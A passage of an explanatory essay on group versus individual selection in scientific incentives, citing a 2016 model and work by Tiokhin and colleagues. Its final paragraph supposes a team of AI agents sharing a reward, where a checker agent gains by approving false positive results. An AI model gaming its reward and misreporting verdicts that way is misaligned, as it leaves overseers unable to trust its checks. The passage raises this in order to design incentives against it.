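
Here *w* is success, and each *β* measures how strongly success rises with the trait, first for whole groups and then for individuals within a group. A trait that lowers individuals' success within their group can still spread if it helps the group enough and groups differ enough in how common it is. Science could shift selection toward groups by basing part of a researcher's promotion on the department's performance, or by sharing resources more equally within departments.

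Whether group rewards favor rigor depends on how the group earns them. If departments compete on number of papers, careless labs help their colleagues. By the figures from the 2016 model, replacing one of ten careful labs with a careless one would raise a department's output by 77%. Both terms of the equation would then favor carelessness, because most of the harm from false findings falls on people outside the department. Group rewards would favor rigor only if false findings hurt the group itself, as in a company that has to turn its discoveries into working drugs. Tiokhin and colleagues recognize that groups can game weak measures as individuals can, and they don't yet recommend specific policies.

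Group rewards could be counterproductive for a team of AI agents in which one proposes ideas, another tests them and a third checks the results. If all three share a reward for positive results, the checker gains by approving false ones. Developers should instead reward the checker for accurate verdicts, measured on cases where they already know the answer.
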